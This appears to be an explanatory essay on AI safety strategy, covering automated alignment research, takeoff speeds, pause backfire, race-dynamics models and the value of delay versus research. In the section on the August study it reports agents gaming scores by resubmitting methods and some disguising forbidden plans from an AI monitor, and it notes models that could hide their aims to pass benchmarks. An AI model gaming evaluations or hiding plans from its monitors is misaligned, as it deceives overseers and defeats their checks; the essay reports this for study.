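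Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on one of these directions, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for humans who have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. On a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full potential, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

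A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten ways models misbehave, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and exploiting a badly designed reward. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in writing before seeing how well it worked. It then trained a small open model using that method for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate AI monitor read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

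Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behaviour, using a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve one benchmark therefore scored zero, even if it greatly improved the others. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

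Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped when another AI tried to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found better methods for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the training chips, which is less than one researcher's eight-hour day. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

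The comparison favored the agents. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

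Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the situation that matters most, where a weaker AI has to align a stronger successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

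All of this concerns failures that people already know how to measure. The agents couldn't work on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and a model that hid its aims well enough would pass the existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported results came from cheating, though future agents may hide it better.

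Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to go wrong on questions that lack a benchmark, even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden goals. If developers train AI on human approval, the remaining errors will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies is weaker evidence than it looks.

Capability research has fewer of these problems because its results are easier to measure. AI labour may therefore speed up capabilities more than safety, a worry Chen and colleagues share. If so, automation alone will not keep safety research ahead, and there is still a case for slowing capability research while safety research catches up.

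### Where one more researcher matters

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that the kind of research worth doing depends on takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people already worried about extinction do most of the alignment research, and they can treat it like any other technical problem. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems show many of the same faults first, and companies put a lot of work into fixing them. To add to that work, researchers have to predict what the companies will neglect.

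Shlegeris gave the example of using AI to help people check the answers of other AIs. He had once seen such schemes as original proposals, but came to think developers would use at least the simple versions anyway, since anyone with a capable AI would ask it to help evaluate the next one. The researchers who proposed the schemes were partly forecasting what the industry would do.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had advised technical researchers to prepare mostly for a fast takeoff, when few others would be helping. If Shlegeris's argument is right, researchers can do useful work in a slow takeoff too, but "more safety research" is too vague a recommendation. Several of the faults described in the August study, such as making false claims or obeying instructions hidden in a document, annoy paying customers, and agents can now work on them cheaply. One more person probably adds more by working on problems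 that have no benchmark, including how to judge whether an AI is scheming.

### Cautious developers at the frontier

Some people extend the argument to capability research by careful companies. Anthropic has defended its own strategy this way, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders than to leave the lead to others.

A leading company can influence the rest of the industry. *Ways to buy time* mentions Anthropic's 2022 policy of not publishing capability advances beyond the state of the art, which Anthropic hoped other labs would copy. A summary of Shah's interview by Wiblin quotes him calling company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe on a technical level. Leading companies also have evidence that nobody else can get. The test on the early version of Opus 4.8 required an unreleased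 model, and outsiders couldn't have discovered that the April method failed on Anthropic's production system.

A careful company that is ahead can also use its lead to work on safety. Even Larsen and colleagues, who wanted delay, asked strategists to work out when speeding up capabilities might make sense, for example if a less careful lab were about to overtake OpenAI.

One objection is that all this speeds up the race to build AGI. Habryka wrote in 2022 that many talented people had joined AI labs to gain influence and trust, but that the main effect had been to build AGI faster, with very limited success at changing the companies' course. Anthropic now says that automating alignment research matters more "as AI begins to build itself", and Anthropic is helping to speed up that process.

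Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of its lead the company uses for safety research. Suppose a careful developer makes dangerous AI arrive six months sooner and ends up three months ahead of its rivals. If a month of research just before the most dangerous systems is worth five ordinary months, the low end of Larsen and colleagues' guess, then using the whole lead gains the equivalent of 15 months, against the six lost. Using only one month of it gains five, and the world would have been better off without the company. The company could promise to use the whole lead, but Shah expects companies to drop public commitments of this kind when it suits them.

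### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for not intervening on takeoff speed. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. In slides on the same work, Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. If adoption is that slow anyway, a campaign to slow AI down would achieve little.

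They want governments to improve resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls attempts to keep dangerous AI in a few hands brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. If AI makes hacking easier, for example, one leaked model could defeat such a policy. A hospital with updated software and good backups would still have some protection, whichever model the attacker used.

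This argument counts against restraint but does little to support alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations are mostly about public policy and include spreading AI more widely. They also depend on governments. According to the follow-up, governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and without this investment policymakers may have to fall back on extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

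AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Even if everyone else adopts it slowly, the companies that build AI can use it in their own research immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore makes restraint unnecessary only if AI inside those companies can't become dangerous before the rest of the economy catches up.

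## The case for faster, more centralised or more secret development

Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to slow takeoff because they expect AI to spread gradually anyway. Other people agree with the campaigners in section two that takeoff speed, concentration and secrecy matter a great deal, but want to move at least one of them in the opposite direction. Some want companies to build human-level AI sooner because they think takeoff would then be slower. Some would replace several companies that leak secrets with a single secure project. Others think developers take fewer risks when they know less about their rivals. Few people hold all of these views.

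### Building early while computing power is scarce

The argument for speed became well known in 2023 through OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff. He expected the two to go together because, if AGI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be less of a compute overhang.

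A compute overhang, meaning unused computing power, can grow quickly. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run quadruples every year and developers use all of it. If a two-year moratorium stops large training runs while chip factories keep working, the first model trained afterwards can use sixteen times as much compute as the last one trained before the moratorium. Without the moratorium, people would have had a model in between to test and get used to. An overhang can also build up without a moratorium. If researchers discover how to build human-level AI only after chips have become cheap and plentiful, they can run a huge number of copies straight away.

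*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument in more detail, though neither of its authors worked at OpenAI or was fully convinced by the argument. They accept that the best outcome is for AGI to arrive late and then improve slowly. But they think a late arrival makes a slow takeoff less likely, because by then there may be better chips, more money for training and more labs in the race, including Chinese ones. A leading lab might therefore be right to use up the spare compute now, even if that makes AGI arrive sooner.

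This trade is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. The paper argues that it is, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments could respond to AI they had seen in use, and the public would have time to adapt. Larsen and colleagues also valued late months more highly but concluded that people should slow AI down. The disagreement is partly about whether slowing AI now reduces the time available later.

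One commenter guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the later, more dangerous period by about three months. If a late month is worth five early ones, the low end of Larsen and colleagues' estimate, the pause gains six early months and loses the equivalent of fifteen. But if chip makers cut production during the pause, so that the later period shrinks by only one month, the loss falls to the equivalent of five early months, which is less than the six gained. The overhang argument against a pause therefore depends on how chip production would respond.

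Another commenter objected that a company can choose when to build AI, but can't simply choose a slow takeoff. He imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is very hard, so acceleration cuts the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, acceleration raises the chance of survival from 3% to 25%. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on survival being very unlikely in the first world even without acceleration. If patient work could give that world a 60% chance and acceleration cut this to 10%, acceleration would be worse overall.

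A developer who wants to build AGI while compute is scarce also has a reason not to make compute plentiful. Critics pointed this out in early 2024, when Altman was trying to raise money for a vast expansion of chip production.

OpenAI's statement proposed moving quickly at first and slowing down later. It expected that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased their training compute. Supporters of this plan therefore have to say when the slowdown should begin. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025, and that AI agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful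 tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help at least once. But if AI is already speeding up AI research, further acceleration uses up the months that moving early was meant to save. By that autumn, OpenAI was supporting Amodei's call for the leading developers to slow down together.

### How a pause could backfire

A pause could make takeoff faster even without a build-up of unused chips. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, AI capability depends on how much money developers spend on training, how much computation each dollar buys, and how much capability they get from each unit of computation (software efficiency). Each input can improve only so much, and takeoff starts when total capability reaches a fixed level. If a pause means that money and hardware contribute more of that total, software contributes less, and more software improvements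 are left for automated researchers to find during takeoff. They can find these quickly because software improvements don't require new factories.

For example, suppose takeoff starts after ten units of progress, and software can improve by ten units in total. Normally, money and hardware supply six of the units needed to start takeoff and software supplies four, which leaves six units of software progress for the takeoff itself. If a pause holds back software research while budgets and chips continue to grow, money and hardware might supply eight units and software only two. The AI researchers would then have eight units of software progress left to find, a third more than without the pause.

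Heavy spending on training also produces more AI researchers, since the computers that trained an AI can then run copies of it. The author assumes that spending a hundred times as much on training allows ten times as many copies, which do only about three times as much research because they are so alike. In one run of the takeoff model, when developers raise their spending towards its ceiling three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. The author chose some of the inputs arbitrarily and warned that the direction of the change matters more than the figures.

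This result is as much a problem for OpenAI's argument as for a pause, because OpenAI's progress relied heavily on larger and more expensive training runs. In the model, the safer way to speed up is to get more out of existing models. It might be better to run ten AI researchers in 2029, at a thousand times the normal cost, than to wait until 2030 and suddenly be able to run 10,000. Open-source developers may also help, since most of them can't afford huge computers and so focus on efficiency. If spending would reach its ceiling before takeoff anyway, raising it earlier doesn't change takeoff speed.

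How much a pause backfires depends on what it stops. A ban on only the largest training runs lets chip designers and software researchers continue, so the overhang grows almost as fast as it can. A ban that also covered research and chip production would leave a much smaller overhang. Governments could also end a pause gradually by raising the compute limit in steps. Carlsmith would have developers meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, which would also prevent them from using all the spare compute at once. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes as before.

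Commenters on the model also argued that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. Governments with enough control could make developers go far more slowly than the technology allows, and a pause might help them gain that control. Another point raised in the comments supported OpenAI's argument, because the stock of chips that a developer could buy for one huge training run grows as the world spends more on chips, so early spending gives the stock less time to grow.

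A pause can also backfire by changing who leads. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause because researchers need compute for their experiments, though automated research could speed it up. This is why Carlsmith is much less confident about enforcing a pause for decades than for a few years. Secret research teams are also harder for inspectors to find than data centres.

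People who think alignment is already going well see more to lose from a pause. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that critics confuse alignment with resistance to manipulation. Users can trick GPT-4 into saying something harmful, but they can trick a well-meaning human assistant too. This is a fair point about definitions, but it gives little reassurance about systems far more capable than their supervisors.

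Bostrom has made a different case for speed. Like Carlsmith, he weighs how much each year of delay would reduce AI risk against the deaths that would occur in that year, but he counts only people alive today, whose lives safe superintelligence might greatly lengthen. By Carlsmith's account, Bostrom's model supports a slowdown of a few years at most. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism of this kind abhorrent in present circumstances. Carlsmith objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a short delay.

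### A government-led project with tight security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for centralisation and secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that vast numbers of such systems could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought the country that led during this period could gain a decisive military advantage, and he wanted that country to be the United States, working with its allies, rather than China.

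Aschenbrenner did not think private companies could manage this. He thought their security was too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights or the research ideas behind them, and that a stolen idea could save a rival years of work. Protecting them would require strict vetting, isolated facilities and help from intelligence agencies. He also thought a technology this powerful should be under a democratic government's chain of command. He expected the United States to set up some form of national project by 2027 or 2028, with researchers from the leading labs taking part.

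Safety was a large part of his case. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to solve an alignment problem and still be in front, while the leaders of a country only two months ahead will be under great pressure to carry on. By this reasoning, strong security protects the time available for safety work, and a clear lead would also put the United States in a better position to offer China a deal on the peaceful use of AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, gives this some support. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

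Whether a national project is wise depends partly on how China would respond. As in Grace's model, each country may do best by copying the other. In Carlsmith's two-country example, racing against a rival that would have held back raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and few gains in national power would justify that. A crash programme could convince a hesitant rival that it must race. Hendrycks and colleagues have since suggested that rival states would threaten to sabotage such a project.

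A lead is also less useful if everyone is trying to get one. Carlsmith notes that when all the developers race for a lead they can later use to work on safety, the winner's lead may be very short. The country would then have taken the risks of racing without the benefit Aschenbrenner hoped for.

Carlsmith's central worry about plans to restrain AI is that they may concentrate too much power. A government could regulate AI companies the way an aviation regulator certifies aircraft, building none itself and letting several manufacturers compete under its rules. If it merged the companies into a single project, the same authority would develop the most powerful AI, decide whether it was safe and choose how to use it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson have likewise argued against a single Western project, largely because it would concentrate power.

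None of this makes Aschenbrenner's concern about China unreasonable. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could lose democracies their lead, and that permanent authoritarian rule might follow. But a government could help several independent companies guard their model weights and vet their staff without merging them into a single project. This would address much of the worry about theft while concentrating less power.

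### Why secrecy and fewer rivals might reduce risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives another reason to want fewer and more secretive developers. In its mathematical model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

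A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's successful AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team that abandons all safety gains one point, so when μ is small, recklessness can easily outweigh a difference in ability.

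Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Their positions are then identical, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The team's expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival wins, a difference of es, so the expected gain from reducing safety is εes/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the team now has an extra ε chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). When μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety.

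In the private case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful because they are likely to win even with the extra care.

In the public case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. This means a leader with a small advantage has to take large risks to keep it.

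These choices give the following probabilities of disaster:

- No information: 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and otherwise 0
- Private information: 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is below en − e + 1, and otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ]
- Public information: 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is below e, and otherwise (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] − μ/[e(n + 1)] + 1

For example, when μ = 2 and e = 1, the public formula for two teams gives 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12. The other results are below.

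| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues call it an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when people learn it. But in this example the number of teams affects the risk far more than what they know about one another. Keeping capabilities private reduces the risk by about eight percentage points with two teams, but by only half a point with five, from 67.2% to 66.7%. Cutting the number of teams from five to two reduces the risk by at least 25 points, whatever the teams know.

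Armstrong and colleagues note two exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% if capabilities are private and 67% if they are public. More teams can also be safer when capabilities are private and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. But with μ at 2, the risk rises from 19% with two teams to 44% with five.

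Secrecy can make a race more dangerous if it increases enmity between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may make it harder to build trust. In their model, with two teams and μ = 2, the risk is 23% when information is public and enmity is 0.5. If both teams become secretive and this raises enmity to 1, the risk rises to 33%, even though secrecy lowers the risk when enmity stays at either 0.5 or 1.

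The same problem affects a national project. If six secretive developers race with μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 71%. Merging five of them into one project leaves two teams and reduces the risk to 33%, which appears to strongly support Aschenbrenner. But commercial rivals may be less hostile to each other. With six developers and an enmity of 0.25, the risk is only 24%, so turning a mild commercial race into a bitter one between two states would raise it to 33%.

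### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model of a race between two states with scores k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)], where m is how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% when m is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

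This changes the result about information. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer. States that can see they are far apart have little reason to cut corners, and even close rivals gain less by doing so when luck plays a large part. States that can't see each other have to allow for a close race, so they become careful more slowly as m falls. No information is still at least as safe as private information.

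Secrecy about capabilities looks better if powerful AI will come mainly from scaling up known methods, because a small lead would then count for more, and worse if success requires new ideas that any of several developers might find. Early research on the atomic bomb resembled the second case. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty narrowed, the United States spent heavily to get the bomb sooner, and went ahead with the Trinity test while some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

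Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples of secrecy both intensifying races and restraining them. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented some of that race. South Africa, however, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals, whereas the public launch of Sputnik pushed the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but can't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit each combination of secrecy and relative strength. In the missile case, the Soviets also deliberately exaggerated their strength rather than just keeping it secret.

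Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology is dangerous too, both states invest less in safety, because taking care still slows a state down but now reduces only part of the danger. This weakens the argument that a responsible country can make the world safe by staying in front, since a desperate rival's AI could still cause a catastrophe even if its own is reliable.

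### What the models leave out

Making AI safer doesn't necessarily slow developers down by an equal amount. Customers prefer AI systems that follow instructions, and Chen and colleagues found that AI agents could fix some kinds of misbehaviour with few resources. Even fierce competitors may adopt a safety measure that barely slows them down. Theoretical models that assume a direct trade-off between safety and speed fit better when safety requires months of testing before a company can use its best system.

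In both models, each team also knows exactly how much danger its choices create. Real AI developers don't know this, and they disagree about it. A company that thinks disaster is nearly impossible will cut corners even for a small gain, while one that overestimates the danger may stop too early. Better evaluations could therefore change how developers behave, even if their number and their hostility to one another stayed the same.

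The safest case in the 2013 model, in which teams don't know their own capabilities, is probably no longer available. Armstrong and colleagues thought this effectively described the teams of their day, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can test their models on hard tasks and measure how much these models speed up their own research. They can still keep the results from rivals, so the choice now is mostly between private and public information. Which of these is safer in the model depends on enmity and decisiveness, and nobody has measured either for AI companies.

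The teams also choose their safety levels only once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals, change course and make agreements. Real developers' capabilities are not independent either, because staff change jobs and companies copy one another's methods. Secrecy slows this copying and may preserve a careful developer's lead, but it also stops good safety methods from spreading.

Finally, the models cover only what teams know about each other's capabilities. In equilibrium, each team correctly predicts how careful its rivals will be, but real companies have to guess, and one that underestimates its rivals' caution may cut back its own unnecessarily. Information about capabilities also reaches governments and customers, who don't appear in the models and might respond by demanding more safety. Neither model gives a reason against a developer publishing its safety measures, or showing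 its test results to a trusted regulator, while keeping its training methods secret.

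## What a year of delay is worth compared with research

Slowing AI down and doing safety research both increase the amount of safety work that researchers finish before dangerous AI arrives. That amount is roughly the number of researchers, times how much each does in a month, times the number of months left. A 1% increase in any of the three has the same effect on the total, so delay and research can both be measured in researcher-months.

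The multiplier argument from section two can be written as a formula. Suppose p people do safety research and dangerous AI is n months away. An average researcher who stays in research contributes n researcher-months, while one who delays dangerous AI by m months adds m × p researcher-months. Delay is the better choice if m is greater than n/p.

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. If dangerous AI is three years away, a researcher who leaves to work on delay gives up 36 researcher-months, and has to delay AI by 36/600 of a month, or just under two days, to make up for them. A researcher five times as productive as the average would need to delay it by about nine days. A one-year delay would add 7,200 researcher-months, which is what 200 extra researchers would do in three years.

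These figures make delay look like a bargain, but they don't show that anybody can delay AI by two days.

### How many people one campaigner has to offset

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues proposed moving researchers into "buying time." One critic replied that buying time looked about 100 times less efficient on average than safety research, because there were perhaps 300 safety researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities.

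This reply assumes that one person working on delay cancels out the work of one person working on capabilities. Suppose more generally that a campaigner can offset the work of L of the C people advancing capabilities, where L is the campaigner's leverage. Then n months of campaigning delays dangerous AI by about nL/C months. The p safety researchers gain pnL/C researcher-months, and the campaigner gives up n, so the ratio of research gained to research given up is Lp/C.

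With the 2022 figures and a leverage of 1, the ratio is 300/30,000, or 1/100. Three years of campaigning would delay AI by about 53 minutes, but the delay would have to be three and a half days to match the value of research. With a leverage of 100, campaigning and research are worth the same. Larsen and colleagues had estimated that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research, which implies a leverage of 150 to 500 with these head counts. The two calculations use the same arithmetic and differ only in the leverage they assume.

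Another participant in the 2022 debate objected that the number of capability researchers should cancel out of the comparison, because their work makes every approach to safety harder. That is right if m doesn't depend on C, as with a law limiting training runs, which applies to 30,000 people as easily as to 3,000. But a campaigner who has to persuade researchers one at a time makes less progress in a larger field, which also has more people whose income depends on ignoring the campaigner. Safety research meets less of this resistance.

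### Newer head counts

The 2022 figures are out of date. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported a March 2026 estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The last column below gives C/p, the leverage at which delay and research are worth the same.

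| Head count used | Safety | Capabilities | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, 2022 guesses | 300 | 30,000 | 100 |
| Safety in 2025, capabilities as guessed in 2022 | 600 | 30,000 | 50 |
| Safety in 2025, all staff at the four companies in 2026 | 600 | 11,000 | 18 |
| Inside the four companies only, 2026 | 373 | 10,600 | 28 |

The 11,000 figure is a poor replacement for the 30,000 because it includes lawyers and salespeople and leaves out Meta, the Chinese companies and the universities. If the wider capabilities workforce has doubled since 2022, as the safety workforce has, the leverage needed is still 100.

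The safety figures are also unreliable. The 2025 count covers organisations that focus on safety, so it misses academics who do similar work under another name, and it includes few Chinese groups. It gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, while Glass.ai found 119. Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who report software flaws for a reward, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all told Mint that Glass.ai's estimates were too low, without offering better ones. AI agents now do some of the research, and a delay gives them more time too, so counting only people understates the value of a month of delay.

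Head counts also suggest that advocacy for a delay is more neglected than technical safety research. Between 2022 and 2025, technical safety work grew from about 300 people to 600, and non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. But most of the non-technical staff studied policy or worked for regulators. Fewer than 80 worked at organisations whose main activity was advocacy, and not all of those organisations wanted a delay. One more person would add over 1% to the advocacy staff and less than 0.2% to the technical staff.

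### Whether anyone has that much leverage

A leverage of 18 or even 100 isn't absurd. The people who run AI companies direct thousands of staff, and outsiders sometimes influence those leaders. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objecting employees, investigative journalists and well-informed critics have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing staff who decide their employer doesn't.

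Leverage can also change quickly. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. According to the pollster David Shor, AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came through the room with questions.

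This is evidence of attention, and nobody has converted it into months of delay. It also covers only the successes. The average has to include campaigners who were ignored and those who made matters worse, which Rohin Shah thought was common. Suppose a campaigner has a 1% chance of a success that offsets 5,000 capability researchers, and a 10% chance of a blunder that adds the equivalent of 300, perhaps by drawing talented people into the race. Average leverage is then 50 − 30, or 20, which beats research in only one of the table's four rows.

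### Not all months are equal

Larsen and colleagues thought a month of research just before the most dangerous systems might be worth five to ten ordinary months. Bostrom has since built this idea, which people often call "end time", into a model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He divides the wait into the time until somebody can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and launching it. He assumes that once researchers have the real system to work on, safety progress will be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, back at the old rate for several years, and then very slow.

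Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In some versions of the model, it is worth reaching AGI sooner, because the productive period then starts earlier and the total wait is shorter. This result depends on the rates Bostrom chose and on his assumption that the danger begins at launch. If a powerful system can escape or do serious damage while researchers are still testing it, the productive period is also dangerous, and there is less reason to hurry towards it.

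Delaying early can also make it harder to delay later. If a careful company stops now and loses its lead, it will have no time to spare when its systems become dangerous. Bostrom adds that people who sit through a pause that comes too early may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one.

People disagree about how far off end time is. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* (November 2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and also that they might not. If n is only 12 months, a researcher gives up less by leaving, and the break-even delay falls to about 15 hours. But a campaign would also have less time to achieve anything.

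### Work that has to happen in order

Under the formula m × p, one month for 600 people counts the same as 600 months for one person. This understates the value of delay for research that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a project has six four-month steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. The project takes two years however many people join. If dangerous AI is 20 months away, hiring another hundred researchers won't get the project done in time, but a four-month delay would give the researchers long enough to finish.

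Better tools can have the opposite effect. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* considers projects whose results have no immediate use, when a later technology will make research much more efficient. If a project would take four years today, and tools that arrive in two years will cut it to six months, a researcher who waits for the tools will finish sooner. Anyone who expects AI to do most alignment research should therefore value today's research less. They should also value a month's delay now less, unless it also lengthens the period when the better tools are available.

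### How developers respond

The calculations so far apply only if a delay holds every developer back equally. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one and pauses for nine months. The careless company then builds dangerous AI first, six months after the careful company would have, and the last three months of the pause add no further delay. The 600 researchers get 3,600 researcher-months instead of 5,400. They also have to hope that the careless company will use what they find.

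Research has a similar weakness. *A simple model of agi deployment risk* compares the chance of a disaster with the benefits of deploying AI, and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a company will launch any system with less than a 10% chance of causing a disaster. It holds back a new system with a 12% chance, then launches it when researchers publish a method that cuts the risk to 8%. The method makes the system safer, but it also removes the company's reason to wait until the risk is 2%.

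Developers may therefore use some of the gain from research to move faster, which is one reason to doubt that research and delay are separate options. This is less of a problem if someone other than the developer decides when a system is safe enough.

### What delay costs

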